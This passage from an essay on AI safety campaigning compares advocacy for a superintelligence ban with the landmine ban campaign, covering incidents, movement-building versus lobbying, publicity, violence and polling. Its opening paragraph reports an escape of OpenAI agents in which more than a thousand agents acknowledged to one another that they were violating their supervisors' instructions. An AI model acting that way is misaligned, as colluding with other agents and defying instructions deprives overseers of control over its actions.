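The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave campaigners a real incident to cite. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part, looking for answers to their assignment, and that they acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The story reached legislation within weeks, faster than the first reports on mine victims did.

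However, frontier AI has not maimed people as landmines did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news about AI harms. OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) labels the coverage of the American bill a hazard rather than an incident, because it reported no actual harm to people or property. Hugging Face could argue that being hacked was a harm, but a company cannot testify at conferences for years as landmine survivors did. The landmine campaign also had a casualty count it could update every year. The incident reports that California now requires could supply a similar series if officials published enough detail.

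AI incidents work more like Norinco's leaflet on blinding lasers, which made a danger credible to officials who had little use for the weapon. But governments and companies that want frontier AI can respond to an AI's escape by promising stronger containment, just as police responded to wrongful arrests with stricter rules.

Relying on incidents is also risky for campaigners who expect a catastrophe to come suddenly. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute was similarly impatient after the UN speeches in September, welcoming leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanting practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

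### Mass movement or quiet lobbying

In a broad movement, people whom AI has already harmed, such as teenagers shown in fake nude pictures and workers who have lost their jobs, could play the role that survivors played in the landmine campaign. Safety advocates disagree about whether to build such a movement.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that a popular movement needs a fixed demand, while useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a training limit of 10²⁵ operations, would already be defending an unworkable policy. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because road deaths showed whether they were succeeding, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht therefore expects activists to drift towards easier causes, such as general hostility to technology companies.

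He also fears that organised support would look fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so because the opposition seemed genuine. If safety funders had paid for that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it.

One of his objections is now somewhat weaker, because a month after his essay the Future of Life Institute published its call for a ban on superintelligence, a demand that can stay the same while models improve. But lawyers struggle to define superintelligence.

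Publicity may also speed up the race. Safety researchers long avoided it for this reason, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, and there is some evidence for their concern. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which warned a wide public about the danger, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. A government that learns how powerful superintelligence might be could likewise decide to build it first. The best counterargument is that companies are already racing, so silence would now mostly keep voters uninformed. Campaigners can also stress that nobody could control the system, although listeners may remember only that it would be powerful.

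Violence is a more immediate worry. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that violence can discredit a whole movement. But disruptive, non-violent protest can help moderates. Insulate Britain annoyed the public by blocking roads, but it drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen, but only when people can tell the moderates from the radicals, and he doubts they could if both had the same funders.

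Supporters of building a movement answer that lobbying alone has not worked. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever organises voters will shape the result. A network of pro-industry political funds has reported raising more than $75 million, and safety groups cannot offset that money with expertise.

Polls offer evidence for both sides. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites surveys in which 89 per cent of British respondents wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers and 80 per cent of Americans wanted safety rules even if they slowed development. But a 2025 survey by Seismic found that extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. In March 2026, somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office to protest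 against the AI race.

The landmine campaign could both rouse the French public and lobby diplomats because the members doing each wanted the same ban. Leicht instead proposes a set of narrow organisations, each speaking for a real constituency. His example is the youth group Encode, which has backed laws on child abuse images, sponsored SB 53 and now sponsors Becker's bill. Encode has a better legislative record than any of the protest groups, though none of those laws bans a frontier model.

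The disagreement over data centres shows how hard it would be to hold a single coalition together. Sanders and Steve Bannon both oppose them, and the cause appeals to people who have never heard of superintelligence. But ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls a purely domestic ban "unilateral disarmament", because it would leave adversaries free to build superintelligence. A broad movement would therefore have to decide whether to campaign for its most popular demand over the objections of one of its most effective lobbying groups.
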